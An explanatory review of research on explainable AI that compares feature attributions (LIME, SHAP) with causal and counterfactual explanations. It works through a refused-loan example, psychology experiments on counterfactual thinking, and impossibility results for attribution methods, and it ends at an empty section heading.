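# Do causal explanations help people understand AI decisions better than feature attributions?

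## What the explanations say and how understanding is measured

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research into ways to give people reasons for what a model does. A bank that uses machine learning to train a model on past loans, for example, can end up with a formula containing millions of numbers, and nobody can tell from the formula why it approved or rejected a loan. One common remedy is feature attribution, which scores each input's contribution to the model's output. Another is to name what caused the output, or what would have changed it. People usually explain events to each other in causal terms, so many researchers expected causal explanations to help people understand the model more accurately. Whether they do depends a good deal on what counts as a causal explanation and what counts as understanding.

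### One refused loan

Suppose a woman who earns £30,000 a year and owes £15,000 applies for a loan. The bank's model divides debt by income, and the bank refuses anyone whose ratio is above one third. Hers is 50%, so she is refused. The average applicant earns £50,000 and owes £12,000, a ratio of 24%. Real credit models have many more inputs and no formula this short, but with a model this small, every explanation can be worked out by hand.

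| Kind of explanation | What the applicant receives |
|---|---|
| Feature attribution | A bar chart: average applicant 24, your income +18, your debt +8, your ratio 50 |
| Causal statement | "We refused your application because your debt is high." |
| Counterfactual explanation | "If you had owed £10,000 instead of £15,000, we would have approved your loan." |
| Causal-model explanation | "Your low income also led you to borrow more. On £40,000 a year you would have owed £12,000, and we would have approved your loan." |

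The causal statement gives the least information of these. It names a cause but no figure or alternative, and "because your income is low" would be just as true. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, used statements of this form in an experiment with a simulated app that estimates whether a driver is over the alcohol limit: "John was over the limit because he drank 5 units." The counterfactual version added that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units. The other explanations in the table require some computation.

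### Scores for each input: LIME and SHAP

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME as a way to explain any model without looking inside it. The program makes thousands of altered copies of the case (for a text, copies with words missing) and runs each one through the model. It gives every copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the real case. Then it fits a simple model to the weighted copies, usually a linear one with a cap on the number of inputs, and the coefficients of that simple model are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

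L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where f is the original model, πₓ is the weighting by closeness to the case x, L is the error g makes in imitating f near x, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. In Ribeiro and colleagues' running example a model diagnoses flu, and the doctor sees that "sneeze" and "headache" counted towards the diagnosis while "no fatigue" counted against it.

For the loan applicant, a line fitted very close to her own figures rises by about 3.3 percentage points for each extra £1,000 of debt and falls by about 1.7 for each extra £1,000 of income. The line is a good guide only near those figures. At an income of £40,000, it puts her ratio at one third, just inside the limit, but her true ratio would be 37.5% and the bank would still refuse her. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a model may curve so sharply, even close to the case being explained, that no linear explanation is faithful.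 They suggest measuring the quality of the fit and showing it to the user.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed, borrows the Shapley value from game theory. A feature's Shapley value is its average added contribution over all the orders in which the features could come in. Start with the average applicant's 24%. Put in the woman's income and the ratio becomes 12/30, or 40%, a rise of 16 points; her debt then adds 10 more. In the other order her debt comes in first and adds 6 points (15/50 is 30%), and her income adds 20. Averaging over both orders gives 18 for income and 8 for debt. The general formula is

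φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

where F is the set of all features and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i. The right-hand bracket is what i adds when the model already has the features in S. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly those features come before i.

The formula uses the model's output when some inputs are missing. The calculation above replaces missing inputs with their average values, which is strictly valid only if the inputs are independent and the model is linear. Full SHAP instead averages the output over the values the missing inputs could take. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods whose scores add together, only Shapley values meet three conditions: the scores sum to the model's output, a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when a change to the model makes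 that feature contribute more. LIME's scores also add together, but they may not sum to the output because its weighting is a rule of thumb.

The bar chart shows the applicant that her income did more than her debt to put her above the average, but it doesn't show where the bank's limit lies or how much either figure would have to change to cross it.

### The nearest input with the other answer

That gap is the one Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, set out to fill. They were writing about European data protection law, and they wanted explanations that would help a person understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, without any account of the model's inner workings. Their specimen is an applicant whom a lender refused on £30,000 a year and would have accepted on £45,000. To find such a sentence, a program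 searches for the altered input x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real application, y′ is the output the applicant would need, and d measures the distance between the real application and the altered one. The squared term grows as the output for the altered application gets further from y′. The program raises that term's weight, λ, until the output is close enough to y′. The result is the closest application that gets the other answer.

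Everything then hangs on what "closest" means. Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the changes in all features after dividing each by that feature's median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance of a person from the median:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

If this deviation is £10,000 for income and £5,000 for debt, cutting the woman's debt to £10,000 brings her ratio to one third at a distance of 1. Raising her income to £45,000 does the same at a distance of 1.5, so the program returns the change in debt. The bar chart put income ahead of debt and the counterfactual explanation does not mention income, but both are correct about the same model.

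A poor choice of distance can produce nonsensical counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance-exam score, and asked what changes to those inputs would have given each student an average prediction. With plain squared distance, one counterfactual included a grade average of −1.6. With the scaled distance, the grade averages stayed the same and the exam scores changed. For the Black students in the example, the counterfactuals also changed their race to white, which exposed the network's dependence on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race played no part, because each counterfactual reveals only some of what a decision depends on. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend giving people several.

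Their method can change one figure or several, but it treats them as independent, so a change in one never brings about a change in another. In life, income and debt move together, and the causal-model explanation takes that into account. It needs a structural causal model, which *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) describes as a set of variables together with structural equations. For the loan, one such equation might be

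debt = 27 − 0.3 × income + u

in thousands of pounds, with u standing for everything else that affects how much a person borrows. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that explainable AI is causal inference under another name, sets out the steps. Abduction comes first: work out u from the facts. The equation gives £18,000 of debt on an income of £30,000, the woman owes £15,000, so her u is −3. Then set her income to £40,000 and compute what follows. Her debt becomes 27 − 12 − 3, or £12,000, her ratio falls to 30%, and the bank approves. With her debt held fixed she would have needed £45,000.

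The extra information is only as good as the equation, which someone has to supply. *Position* holds that reliable explanation is impossible without causal information of this kind. But nine years earlier, Wachter and colleagues argued that counterfactual explanations are useful without accurate causal models, which are hard to build and to convey to a layperson. Much of this disagreement comes from an ambiguity in the word "causal".

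### Causes in the model and causes in the world

"Because your debt is high" can be a claim about what changes the model's output or about what causes events in the world, such as borrowers defaulting. To check the claim about the model, one can change the debt on the form and run the model again. This is an intervention, which means setting a variable to a chosen value rather than observing the value it already has. Anyone with access to the model can do this as often as they like. Nobody can observe how the same borrower would have fared with a different debt, which is why causal inference in economics and medicine needs experiments or strong assumptions.

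*From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025) traces how causal inference and explainable AI came to use "counterfactual" differently. Researchers in causal inference choose the "if" (this patient takes the drug) and estimate the "then". Researchers in explainable AI fix the "then" (the bank approves) and search for an "if" that produces it. They search using a model that learned correlations from its training data, and those correlations may not reflect real causes.

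Suppose the woman's brother privately lends her £5,000 and she uses it to pay down her recorded debt. The model's ratio drops to one third and the bank approves the loan, as the counterfactual explanation predicted, but she is no more likely to repay it. The explanation was true of the model, but anyone who took it as advice on becoming a safer borrower misread it.

Attributions are easy to misread in the same way. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (2024) notes that an effect obtained by changing a model's input does not generally indicate a cause in real life. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) gives a medical example in which LIME scores may show what a model of stroke risk depends on, but it would be foolish to choose a treatment based on them. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) distinguishes this mistake, assuming that a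 true account of the model also holds for the world, from the mistake of presenting a mere correlation inside the model as a cause.

The same choice arises within SHAP. If the program has only the woman's income of £30,000, it can fill in the average applicant's debt, £12,000, or the debt typical of people on her income, which is £18,000 by the equation above. The model's output is 40% in one case and 60% in the other. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) calls the first option interventional and the second observational, and compared them on a model that predicted loan defaults. Changing the features that ranked highest on the interventional version lowered the predicted risk far more than changing those that ranked highest on the observational version. The interventional version is therefore better for explaining the model itself.

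Attributions, causal statements and the usual counterfactual explanations all describe the model. Only the causal-model explanation includes an explicit account of the world, or of the task an agent is performing. This difference matters most for recourse, the actions a person can take in the world to obtain a different decision.

### Testing what a person has understood

An explanation is supposed to improve a person's mental model, which is their inner picture of how a system works and what they use to predict its behavior. Nobody can inspect a mental model directly. In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) list eleven ways to elicit one, including thinking aloud, drawing a diagram of the system, spotting planted errors in an explanation and predicting the system's output. They advise using more than one because the results can disagree. In one earlier study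 they cite, people who drew better diagrams of a system were no better at predicting what it would do.

Prediction tests are quick to run and easy to score. In forward simulation, a person predicts the model's output for a new input, such as whether the bank would lend to someone who earns £36,000 and owes £13,000. (It would not, because the ratio is 36%.) Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed the test in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, but in their version the person sees an explanation of the same case they are predicting. Hase and Bansal (2020) pointed out in *Evaluating Explainable AI* that this can reveal the answer, because a LIME explanation may include the predicted probability. Their participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs, predicted new cases, studied the same 16 examples again with explanations added, and then predicted the new cases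 again. Hase and Bansal also made sure that the model was wrong as often as it was right, so that nobody could score well just by knowing the true answers. The test relies on memory, and some participants said they had trouble remembering what they had learned. A low score can therefore mean either that the explanation was useless or that the participant forgot it.

In counterfactual simulation, a person sees one input with its output and predicts how the output would differ if the input were changed. For example, they might predict whether the bank would have approved a woman if she had earned £40,000 and had the same debt. Doshi-Velez and Kim had asked people to find a change that flips the output. Hase and Bansal instead had them predict the result of a given change, which is easier to run at scale. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, apply the same idea to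 language models. A second language model takes the person's place, and the change is a new question about the same passage. The test's weakness is that its results depend on which changes are chosen. Someone who has just read that a debt of £10,000 would have been acceptable can answer a question about £9,000 without understanding the model, but gets little help with a question about income.

In both tests, people answer questions about the model. In practice, people more often want the model's help with a decision of their own, so some experiments score those decisions against the truth. Reliance is a different measure: it is how often a person follows the AI's advice, right or wrong, whereas deciding well means following the advice only when it is right. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, favour scoring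 decisions because a prediction test forces people to study explanations that they could ignore at work. But a decision score depends on the person's own knowledge and the AI's accuracy as well as the explanation, and a person can decide well without understanding the model at all.

The easiest way to measure understanding is to ask users how well they think they understand the system. Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction with an explanation as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system, and their questionnaire includes items on whether the explanation seems complete and has enough detail. However, people tend to overestimate how well they understand complex systems, and their ratings can differ from their test scores.

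Whichever measure researchers choose, they need a group, or a round of the test, without explanations for comparison. People can often guess what a model will do. Hase and Bansal's participants correctly predicted about 63% of the model's outputs on film reviews and 71% on personal income records before seeing any explanations. In decision experiments, the AI's advice itself helps. Buçinca and colleagues had 102 people judge whether the fat content of pictured meals exceeded a given level. Those without AI were right 46% of the time, those who saw only its recommendations 68%, and those who also saw explanations 74%. Without the recommendation-only group, the explanations would have appeared to add 28 points rather than 6.

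The control group also has to be fair. Warren and colleagues gave theirs a bare sentence ("John was over the limit") with the same practice cases and feedback as everyone else, since people learn from feedback too. A comparison of causal explanations with attributions also needs this group because, if both kinds produce the same score, researchers can't otherwise tell whether both helped or neither did.

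Few experiments are of this quality. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched 18,254 papers and found that 128 (0.7%) tested explanations on people. The true share is probably higher, because they examined only papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned such testing. A narrower review cited by Warren and colleagues found user tests in 21% of 117 papers on counterfactual explanation. Many of the 128 papers included little more than a yes-or-no question about whether participants found the system explainable, or compared the new method with an obviously defective one.

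## Why psychologists expected causal explanations to help

When people ask why something happened, they usually expected something else. To find the cause, they imagine how events would have gone if some detail had been different. An explanation that states this alternative should therefore save them work and leave them with a more accurate mental model. Psychologists have good evidence about how people ask for explanations and judge causes. Extending that evidence to AI decisions is an inference, and some findings from the same research count against it.

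### "Why this and not that?"

Miller (2017) made this case to AI researchers in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, which surveyed more than 250 social science publications on explanation. Miller's first conclusion was that when people ask why an event P happened, they are asking why it happened instead of some other event Q. Philosophers call P the fact and Q the foil. People often leave the foil unstated, but the right answer depends on it. In an example from *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), "because he was thirsty" explains why Elmo drank water rather than nothing, but not why he drank water rather than tea.

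The same goes for the woman who earns £30,000, owes £15,000 and cannot get a loan. She may be thinking of a neighbour who also earns £30,000 but owes only £9,000, or of a colleague who also owes £15,000 but earns £50,000. Both owe 30% of their income, and the bank lent to both. "Because your debt is high" explains why the neighbour got a loan and she did not. If she is thinking of the colleague, the explanation is her lower income.

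A question with a foil is also easier to answer. Miller imagines a program that sorts pictures of spiders, beetles, bees and flies. To explain why it labelled a picture "spider" rather than "beetle", the program only has to mention that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six, and can leave out the eyes and wings. *Explainable AI* (2017) credits the philosopher Peter Lipton with the general point that whoever gives the explanation needs to know the difference between the two cases, not every cause of the event. *Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) later turned this into a formal definition using structural causal models. People also seem to prefer such explanations for reasons beyond avoiding complexity, according to *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), which applied Miller's survey to machine learning.

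Two more of Miller's conclusions seemed to favour causes over long lists of scores. People expect to hear one or two of an event's many causes. They also find statistical generalisations unsatisfying without the cause behind them.

### Judging causes by imagining alternatives

In 1973 the philosopher David Lewis defined causation in terms of alternatives, an idea he traced to David Hume. Roughly, C caused E if E would not have happened without C. To decide what would have happened without C, we consider the possible world most like the actual one except that C did not occur. Wachter and colleagues take a similar approach when they search for the nearest input that gets the other answer, but they measure nearness with a distance formula instead of by similarity between worlds.

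The rough version fails when a second cause would have produced the same outcome. Suppose the bank also refuses anyone who has missed a payment, and the woman has missed one. The bank would have refused her even without the debt, but her debt was still a reason for the refusal. Philosophers have refined the definition many times, but psychologists are more interested in whether people actually think this way.

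When people judge whether one billiard ball caused another to move as it did, they consider what would have happened without the first ball. Gerstenberg, Peterson and colleagues (2017), in *Eye-tracking causality*, showed people two balls colliding and asked whether the first had caused the second to go through a gate, or had prevented it from going through. Besides following the collision, people's eyes traced the path the second ball would have taken if the first had not been there. The surer they were that the outcome would have been different, the more strongly they judged the first ball to be the cause.

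People's judgments about causes also depend on which alternatives they think of. In *Imaginative Thought* (Byrne, 2026), Ruth Byrne, a psychologist at Trinity College Dublin, describes an experiment about a runner who takes a legal painkiller, feels tired from its side effects and loses a race by milliseconds. Participants blamed the painkiller more if they knew of another one without side effects, and less if the other one would have had the same side effects. So telling people about an alternative can change what they see as the cause. This is the best reason to expect a counterfactual explanation to help more than one that only states a cause.

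### One possibility or two

Byrne's own theory concerns what people picture when they read causal and counterfactual sentences. *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* (Celar and Byrne, 2023) illustrates it with an exam. If a student says, "Because I had extra time I got high marks," the listener at first pictures one possibility, in which the student had extra time and got high marks, and needs further thought to come up with others. If the student says, "If I had had extra time I would have got high marks," the listener pictures two possibilities from the start: the imagined one, with extra time and high marks, and the actual one, with neither. On this dual-possibility account, a counterfactual gives people more information than a causal statement about the same feature, but takes more mental effort.

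Some of the evidence comes from the inferences people draw. When people are told that the machine would have stopped if Abi had pressed the button, and then that the machine did not stop, they readily conclude that Abi did not press it. They draw that conclusion much less often when the first statement is "if Abi pressed the button the machine stopped". According to Byrne, this is because the second wording does not bring to mind the case where Abi did not press the button and the machine did not stop.

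Eye movements provide a more direct but messier test. *The Comprehension of Counterfactual Conditionals* (Orenes, García-Madruga and colleagues, 2019) reports three experiments, each with 24 Spanish students. The students listened to short stories containing either "if there are oranges, then there are pears" or "if there had been oranges, then there would have been pears". In the first two experiments, they saw four pictures: oranges and pears, the same fruit crossed out, and two pictures of other fruit. After the plain sentence, their gaze settled on the oranges and pears. After the counterfactual, the group as a whole looked more at both the oranges and pears and the crossed-out version. In the first experiment, this began within about two-thirds of a second of the word "oranges".

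Individual students differed widely, which the group average doesn't show. Orenes and colleagues kept data from 41 students across those two experiments. When they heard the counterfactual, 21 looked mainly at the fruit, as they did for the plain sentence, 11 looked mainly at the crossed-out fruit, and only 9 looked at both. These numbers only weakly support the idea that everyone pictures two possibilities from the start, although a person can think of a possibility without looking at a picture of it.

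The plain sentences in that study began with "if", whereas explanations usually use "because". *Orenes et al. on eyetracking causal and counterfactual negation* (Khemlani, 2022) summarises two later experiments in which Orenes, Espino and Byrne compared "because" sentences with counterfactuals. People who heard "because she arrived early, she bought roses" looked only at the words for what had happened. People who heard "if she had arrived early, she would have bought roses" looked first at "roses" and then, for longer, at "no roses".

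Other researchers are less sure that people work out both meanings as they listen. *Understanding Counterfactuality* (Kulakova and Nieuwland, 2016) found that tests given after people had read or heard a counterfactual consistently showed both meanings, but measurements taken during comprehension gave no direct evidence of them. *Making the Question under Discussion explicit shifts counterfactual interpretation* (2022) repeated the first fruit experiment online. Participants generally favoured the imagined situation, but shifted towards the real one when a question drew attention to it.

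This dispute has limited relevance to AI explanations because it is mostly about whether people infer the actual facts from a counterfactual. The loan applicant already knows that she owes £15,000 and that the bank refused her. She doesn't know what would have led the bank to approve her, and nobody doubts that a counterfactual brings that alternative to mind.

### People's causes and their alternatives often differ

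People do not often use counterfactuals to explain events. Byrne describes a study in which participants wrote diary entries about fictional events without being asked to explain anything. They wrote many more causal sentences, such as "I didn't make new friends because I didn't go to my neighbour's party", than counterfactual ones about the friends they would have made if they had gone. This fits the dual-possibility account, in which counterfactuals take extra effort. It also seems to count against recommending counterfactuals on the grounds that people naturally explain things that way.

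People also cite different things in causal and counterfactual explanations. In a well-known example, a man drives home by an unusual route and a drunk driver swerves into him. When asked for the cause, people tend to name the drunk driver. When asked how things could have turned out differently, they tend to say that the man could have taken his usual route. McEleney and Byrne (2006), in *Spontaneous counterfactual thoughts and causal explanations*, similarly found that people thought of counterfactuals more often for events that someone could control, and of causes more often for unexpected events.

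Deighan and Byrne (2025) showed that the wording of the request alone can produce the difference. In their story, a friend can win chocolates by doing a multiplication in her head in 30 seconds. She picks one of two sealed envelopes, gets the harder problem and fails. Participants had to complete her best explanation of what happened. When it began "it wouldn't have happened if", they mostly wrote that she should have picked the other envelope. When it began "it happened because", they mentioned things she couldn't control, such as the time limit or the lack of pen and paper, as often as things she could.

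One reading is that people judge only some causes by imagining alternatives and judge others by their physical force, as with the swerving car. Byrne thinks people draw on the same imagined alternatives for both kinds of explanation but select from them differently. They choose a strong cause that goes along with the outcome when giving a causal explanation, but for a counterfactual they choose whatever is easiest to imagine otherwise, often a background condition that merely allowed the outcome. Spellman and Ndiaye (2008), in *On the relation between counterfactual and causal reasoning*, had already disputed Byrne's distinction between strong causes and enabling conditions on both theoretical and empirical grounds.

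Either way, a counterfactual explanation may not answer the user's question. The lender's program picks debt because that is where the smallest change would lead to approval. An applicant who wants to know the main reason for the refusal could easily assume it was debt.

### Counterfactuals made by people and by programs

Programs also choose different alternatives than people would. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) gave 42 computer science students 50 handwritten digits that a neural network had misread. They told the students the right answer and the network's answer for each digit (a 5 read as a 3, say), and the students edited the image to help the network read it correctly. The researchers ran four counterfactual programs on the same images, including one based on Wachter and colleagues' method. They also ran a small pilot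 in which five people edited 30 misread doodles.

The students made much larger changes to the digits than three of the four programs did. Half of the students were told to make the smallest possible change, and they changed less than the others but still more than the programs designed for small edits. People's edits also made the images more typical of the correct class. When the network mistook a doodle of a helicopter for a mushroom, people drew in the rotor blades, while the programs made barely visible changes to a few pixels. The network's average confidence was 0.94 for the students' digits and between 0.33 and 0.66 for the programs' versions.

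By analogy, a person explaining the refused loan might describe a typical successful borrower, on £50,000 and owing £12,000, instead of the £10,000 debt that only just meets the bank's limit. A change that nobody can see cannot give anyone a second possibility to think about. But viewers learn very little from a typical helicopter about where the network's boundary between helicopters and mushrooms lies, which is what the nearest counterfactual is designed to show. Delaney and colleagues also averaged all the human edits of each image before comparing them with the programs' images, which may have made the human edits look more typical. They studied the counterfactuals that people make, so their results don't show which ones would help people understand the network.

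### What experiments can test

If the dual-possibility account is right, people who read counterfactual explanations should predict a model's decisions better than people who read causal statements about the same feature. For a fair test, the counterfactual must not contain extra facts. "If you had owed £10,000" includes a figure that "because your debt is high" lacks, so any advantage might come from the figure. "Because you have missed a payment" and "if you had not missed a payment" differ only in form. Warren and colleagues, and Celar and Byrne, have compared the two forms in experiments.

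The advantage should also depend on the question people are asked. *What would have happened?* (Gerstenberg, 2022) distinguished between judging whether a ball would go through a gate if another ball were absent and judging whether it would have gone through if the other ball had been absent. The second kind of judgment closely matched people's judgments of cause, but the first did not predict them. Counterfactual simulation is close to the second kind, while forward simulation involves a new case, so a benefit in one test may not carry over to the other.

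If counterfactuals take more effort, their advantage should shrink when people are in a hurry or know little about the subject. Celar and Byrne suggest that people can easily picture both possibilities in a familiar area such as drinking and driving, and they wanted to find out whether people can do the same for chemical safety.

None of this shows that feature attributions are worse. The eye-tracking experiments compared sentences with other sentences, not with bar charts. Attributions can also have the properties that Miller favours in his survey. The applicant's SHAP chart compares her with a foil, the average applicant. That is the wrong foil if she wants to know why the bank refused her, but a program could use an approved applicant as the baseline instead. LIME can limit its explanation to one or two inputs. The interventional version of SHAP already gives causal information about the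 model.

The billiard experiment can count against the need for counterfactual explanations, because people imagined the missing ball's effect without prompting. Perhaps they can also work out the alternative from a bar chart. But they know how balls roll and not how the bank's model combines income and debt, so whether they could get the alternative right depends on how much the scores reveal about the model.

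## What mathematics says each explanation can reveal

If two models behave differently but produce the same explanation, a reader who has only that explanation cannot tell which model made the decision. Researchers can look for such pairs mathematically, before running any experiments on people. Such pairs exist for both feature attributions and counterfactual explanations, and causal accounts of how a neural network works internally have a related problem.

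### Three small rules

Suppose a bank asks loan applicants only whether they have a permanent job (A) and whether somebody will guarantee the loan (B). A man with both applies, and the bank approves his loan. Approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, and the baseline is an applicant with neither, whom the bank refuses.

Under the rule "A and B", whichever of the job and the guarantor is added second moves the output from 0 to 1, and the first adds nothing. Each input adds 1 in one order and 0 in the other, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. Under the rule "A or B", the first input added moves the output to 1 and the second adds nothing, so both Shapley values are again 1/2. The man's bar chart is therefore the same at both banks, and he can't tell from it which rule his bank uses. But if he loses his job, the "and" bank refuses him and the "or" bank still approves him. He can tell the banks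 apart from a counterfactual explanation, because "without a permanent job, we would have refused you" is true only of the "and" bank.

Suppose another bank considers the job and ignores the guarantor. The same sentence is true of this bank, so it no longer distinguishes the rules. The Shapley values do distinguish them, because they are 1 for the job and 0 for the guarantor.

| Rule for approval | Shapley values of A and B | If he lost A | If he lost B |
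|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1/2 and 1/2 | refusal | refusal |
| A or B | 1/2 and 1/2 | approval | approval |
| A alone | 1 and 0 | refusal | approval |

One more counterfactual would have settled the matter, as the last column shows. If having a job or a guarantor never counts against an applicant, a complete list of the smallest losses that reverse the decision determines the whole rule. The bank refuses exactly those applicants who lack everything in at least one entry on the list. Without that condition, even the full list may not determine the rule. A bank that approved people with both or with neither would produce the same list as the "and" bank, although its Shapley values, 0 and 0, would distinguish it. So neither kind of explanation always includes all the information in the other.

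### A large weight that changes no decision

A bank's model usually produces a number, which the bank compares with a cutoff to make its decision. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, argued that attributions explain the number, although people want to know about the decision.

Suppose a permanent job is worth 4 points, a guarantor is worth 10, and the bank approves anyone with at least 5. The man has both, so he scores 14. Because the score is a plain sum, the Shapley values are 4 for the job and 10 for the guarantor. The job supplies more than a quarter of his score, yet it can't change the decision for him or any other applicant, because 10 points are enough without it and 4 points are too few on their own.

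Feature attribution can even give the largest weight to an input that has no effect on the decision. Fernández-Loría and colleagues constructed a score from three yes/no inputs, A + B + 10AC + 10BC, with a positive decision at 1 or more. When all three are present, the score is 22 and the Shapley values are 6 for A, 6 for B and 10 for C. C has the highest value but never changes the decision, because it adds points only when A or B is present, and either of those is enough for a positive decision without C.

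Similarly, the SHAP chart for the woman who earns £30,000 and owes £15,000 gives her debt 8 points, but the bank would still refuse her if she had only the average applicant's debt. It would approve her if she had the average income, so compared with the average applicant, only her income affects the decision. But reducing her debt to £10,000 would also change the decision. Whether an input "affects the decision" therefore depends on the value it is compared with. Fernández-Loría and colleagues' method requires someone to choose that value for every feature. It then looks for a set of features that reverses the decision when all of them take their chosen values, and from which none can be left out. Wachter and colleagues' method requires a measure of distance instead.

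An obvious fix is to run SHAP on the decision instead of the score. For the bank with the 5-point cutoff, this gives the job 0 and the guarantor 1, which is right. In the three-input example, it gives 1/2, 1/2 and 0, so C no longer gets undeserved credit. Fernández-Loría and colleagues accept this fix and use it in their own comparisons. However, the SHAP values then no longer reflect how narrowly an applicant passed.

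The repair doesn't help with the "and" and "or" examples, because their Shapley values were already calculated for the decision. Even after the repair, a value of zero doesn't guarantee that an input is irrelevant. In another of their examples, the decision is positive if C is absent and exactly one of A and B is present, or if all three are present. Someone with all three would get the opposite decision if they lost C. But C's Shapley value is 0, because across the six possible orders of adding the inputs, C adds 1 twice, subtracts 1 twice and changes nothing twice.

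These rules are artificial, so Fernández-Loría and colleagues also looked for the effect in records of 71,938 loans from Lending Club, an American company that matched borrowers with investors. They trained a simple model on 70% of the loans to predict default and simulated a lender that refuses anyone whose predicted risk is above 23%. For one refused applicant, they allowed only the loan amount and the income to vary. SHAP gave each a weight of 1/2, and changing either one to the average would have reversed the refusal. Then they made the lender stricter by 2.5 percentage points. The applicant now needed both a smaller loan and a higher income to be approved, but SHAP still gave each a weight of 1/2. The applicant couldn't have known from the weights alone that asking for less money would be enough for the first lender but not for the stricter one. A few selected loans show that this happens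 with ordinary data, but not how often.

### The same attribution and opposite slopes

With numerical inputs, people often want to know what a modest change would do, such as whether a slightly higher income would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a large family of methods, people cannot in general answer such questions from the attribution.

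One input is enough to see why. Compare these two models:

f(x) = x and g(x) = 3x − 2x²

Suppose two models each have a single input x, with f(x) = x and g(x) = 3x − 2x². Both output 0 at the baseline, x = 0, and 1 at the case to explain, x = 1. Since x is the only input, it gets credit for the whole increase, so its attribution is 1 in both models. But the slope of f is 1 everywhere, while the slope of g is 3 − 4x, which is −1 at x = 1, because g peaks at 9/8 when x = 3/4 and then falls. The attributions therefore don't show that someone who wants a higher output should raise x under f but lower it slightly under g.

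The general theorem assumes that the attribution method has two properties. *Completeness* means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output over the baseline. *Linearity* means that if the model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would have had alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. Integrated gradients follows a straight path from the baseline to the case and adds up the model's slope along the way.

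The theorem also assumes that the model could be any member of a rich class. This class must include models that behave near the case in whatever way the user is asking about and consist of a few straight pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks meet this condition. Finally, the theorem assumes that some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the user cares about, which is nearly always true.

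The proof uses a feature that doesn't interact with the others. By linearity, it gets the score it would have had alone, and by completeness, that score is the output at the case minus the average output over the baseline. Whether the output rises, falls or stays flat near the case, changing the model only further away, where some of the baseline examples lie, can shift the average enough to give the score any value. A model that rises near the case and one that falls there can therefore give the feature the same score, and anyone who relies on the score alone has to treat them alike.

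Bilodeau and colleagues express this as a limit on tests. Suppose a user reads an attribution and decides whether the model has some property. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting the property when it is there, and specificity is the chance of not reporting it when it is absent, both for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A perfect test would score 1 on both. A coin toss scores one half on both, which already reaches the limit.

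A user seeking recourse wants to know whether to raise or lower a feature, but a positive attribution does not establish that raising it will raise the output. A user checking for spurious features wants to know whether the model reacts to something it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray, but an attribution of zero does not establish that the model ignores it. Bilodeau and colleagues mention a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's outcome measure. The theorem shows that this inference is invalid without more knowledge of the model.

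Bilodeau and colleagues offer two reasons to think their worst-case result is relevant to the models people train. First, they took the simple family of curves axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a bell curve, and showed that under mild conditions on the baseline, the attribution and the slope at x = 1 have different signs between a quarter and half of the time. Second, they ran experiments on five tables of data, including one about credit approval, and three collections of images. For each dataset, they trained ten neural networks and explained 20 test cases. They found the right answers by changing one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and measuring the output. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. LIME and the model's slope sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did much better than chance on images.

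The theorem does not rule out every use of attributions. If the model is linear, all these methods recover its behaviour exactly. For very small changes, the slope is reliable by definition. The theorem does not cover LIME, because LIME's scores need not add up to the output, but LIME is at best a guide to the model near the case. The theorem also applies only to users who know nothing about the model beyond the attribution. Someone who knows that a bank never rewards extra debt can rule out the models that would mislead her about the direction of debt's effect. An attribution also remains a correct account of how the output differs from the baseline's, but it can mislead people who use it to answer a different question.

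The most direct way to answer that question is to change the input and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated how many runs it takes to find out whether a model reacts to a feature. If the output never changes more than L times as fast as the feature, the feature moves within a distance δ, and the smallest change worth detecting is ε, then the chance of missing a real effect after n random trials is

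(1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, this is 0.6ⁿ, or about 8% after five trials. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may act together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that catching more than 90% of such effects takes about 20,000 runs for ten pixels of a watermark. A counterfactual explanation reports the result of one such run, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, but one run provides very little information.

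### One point on the boundary

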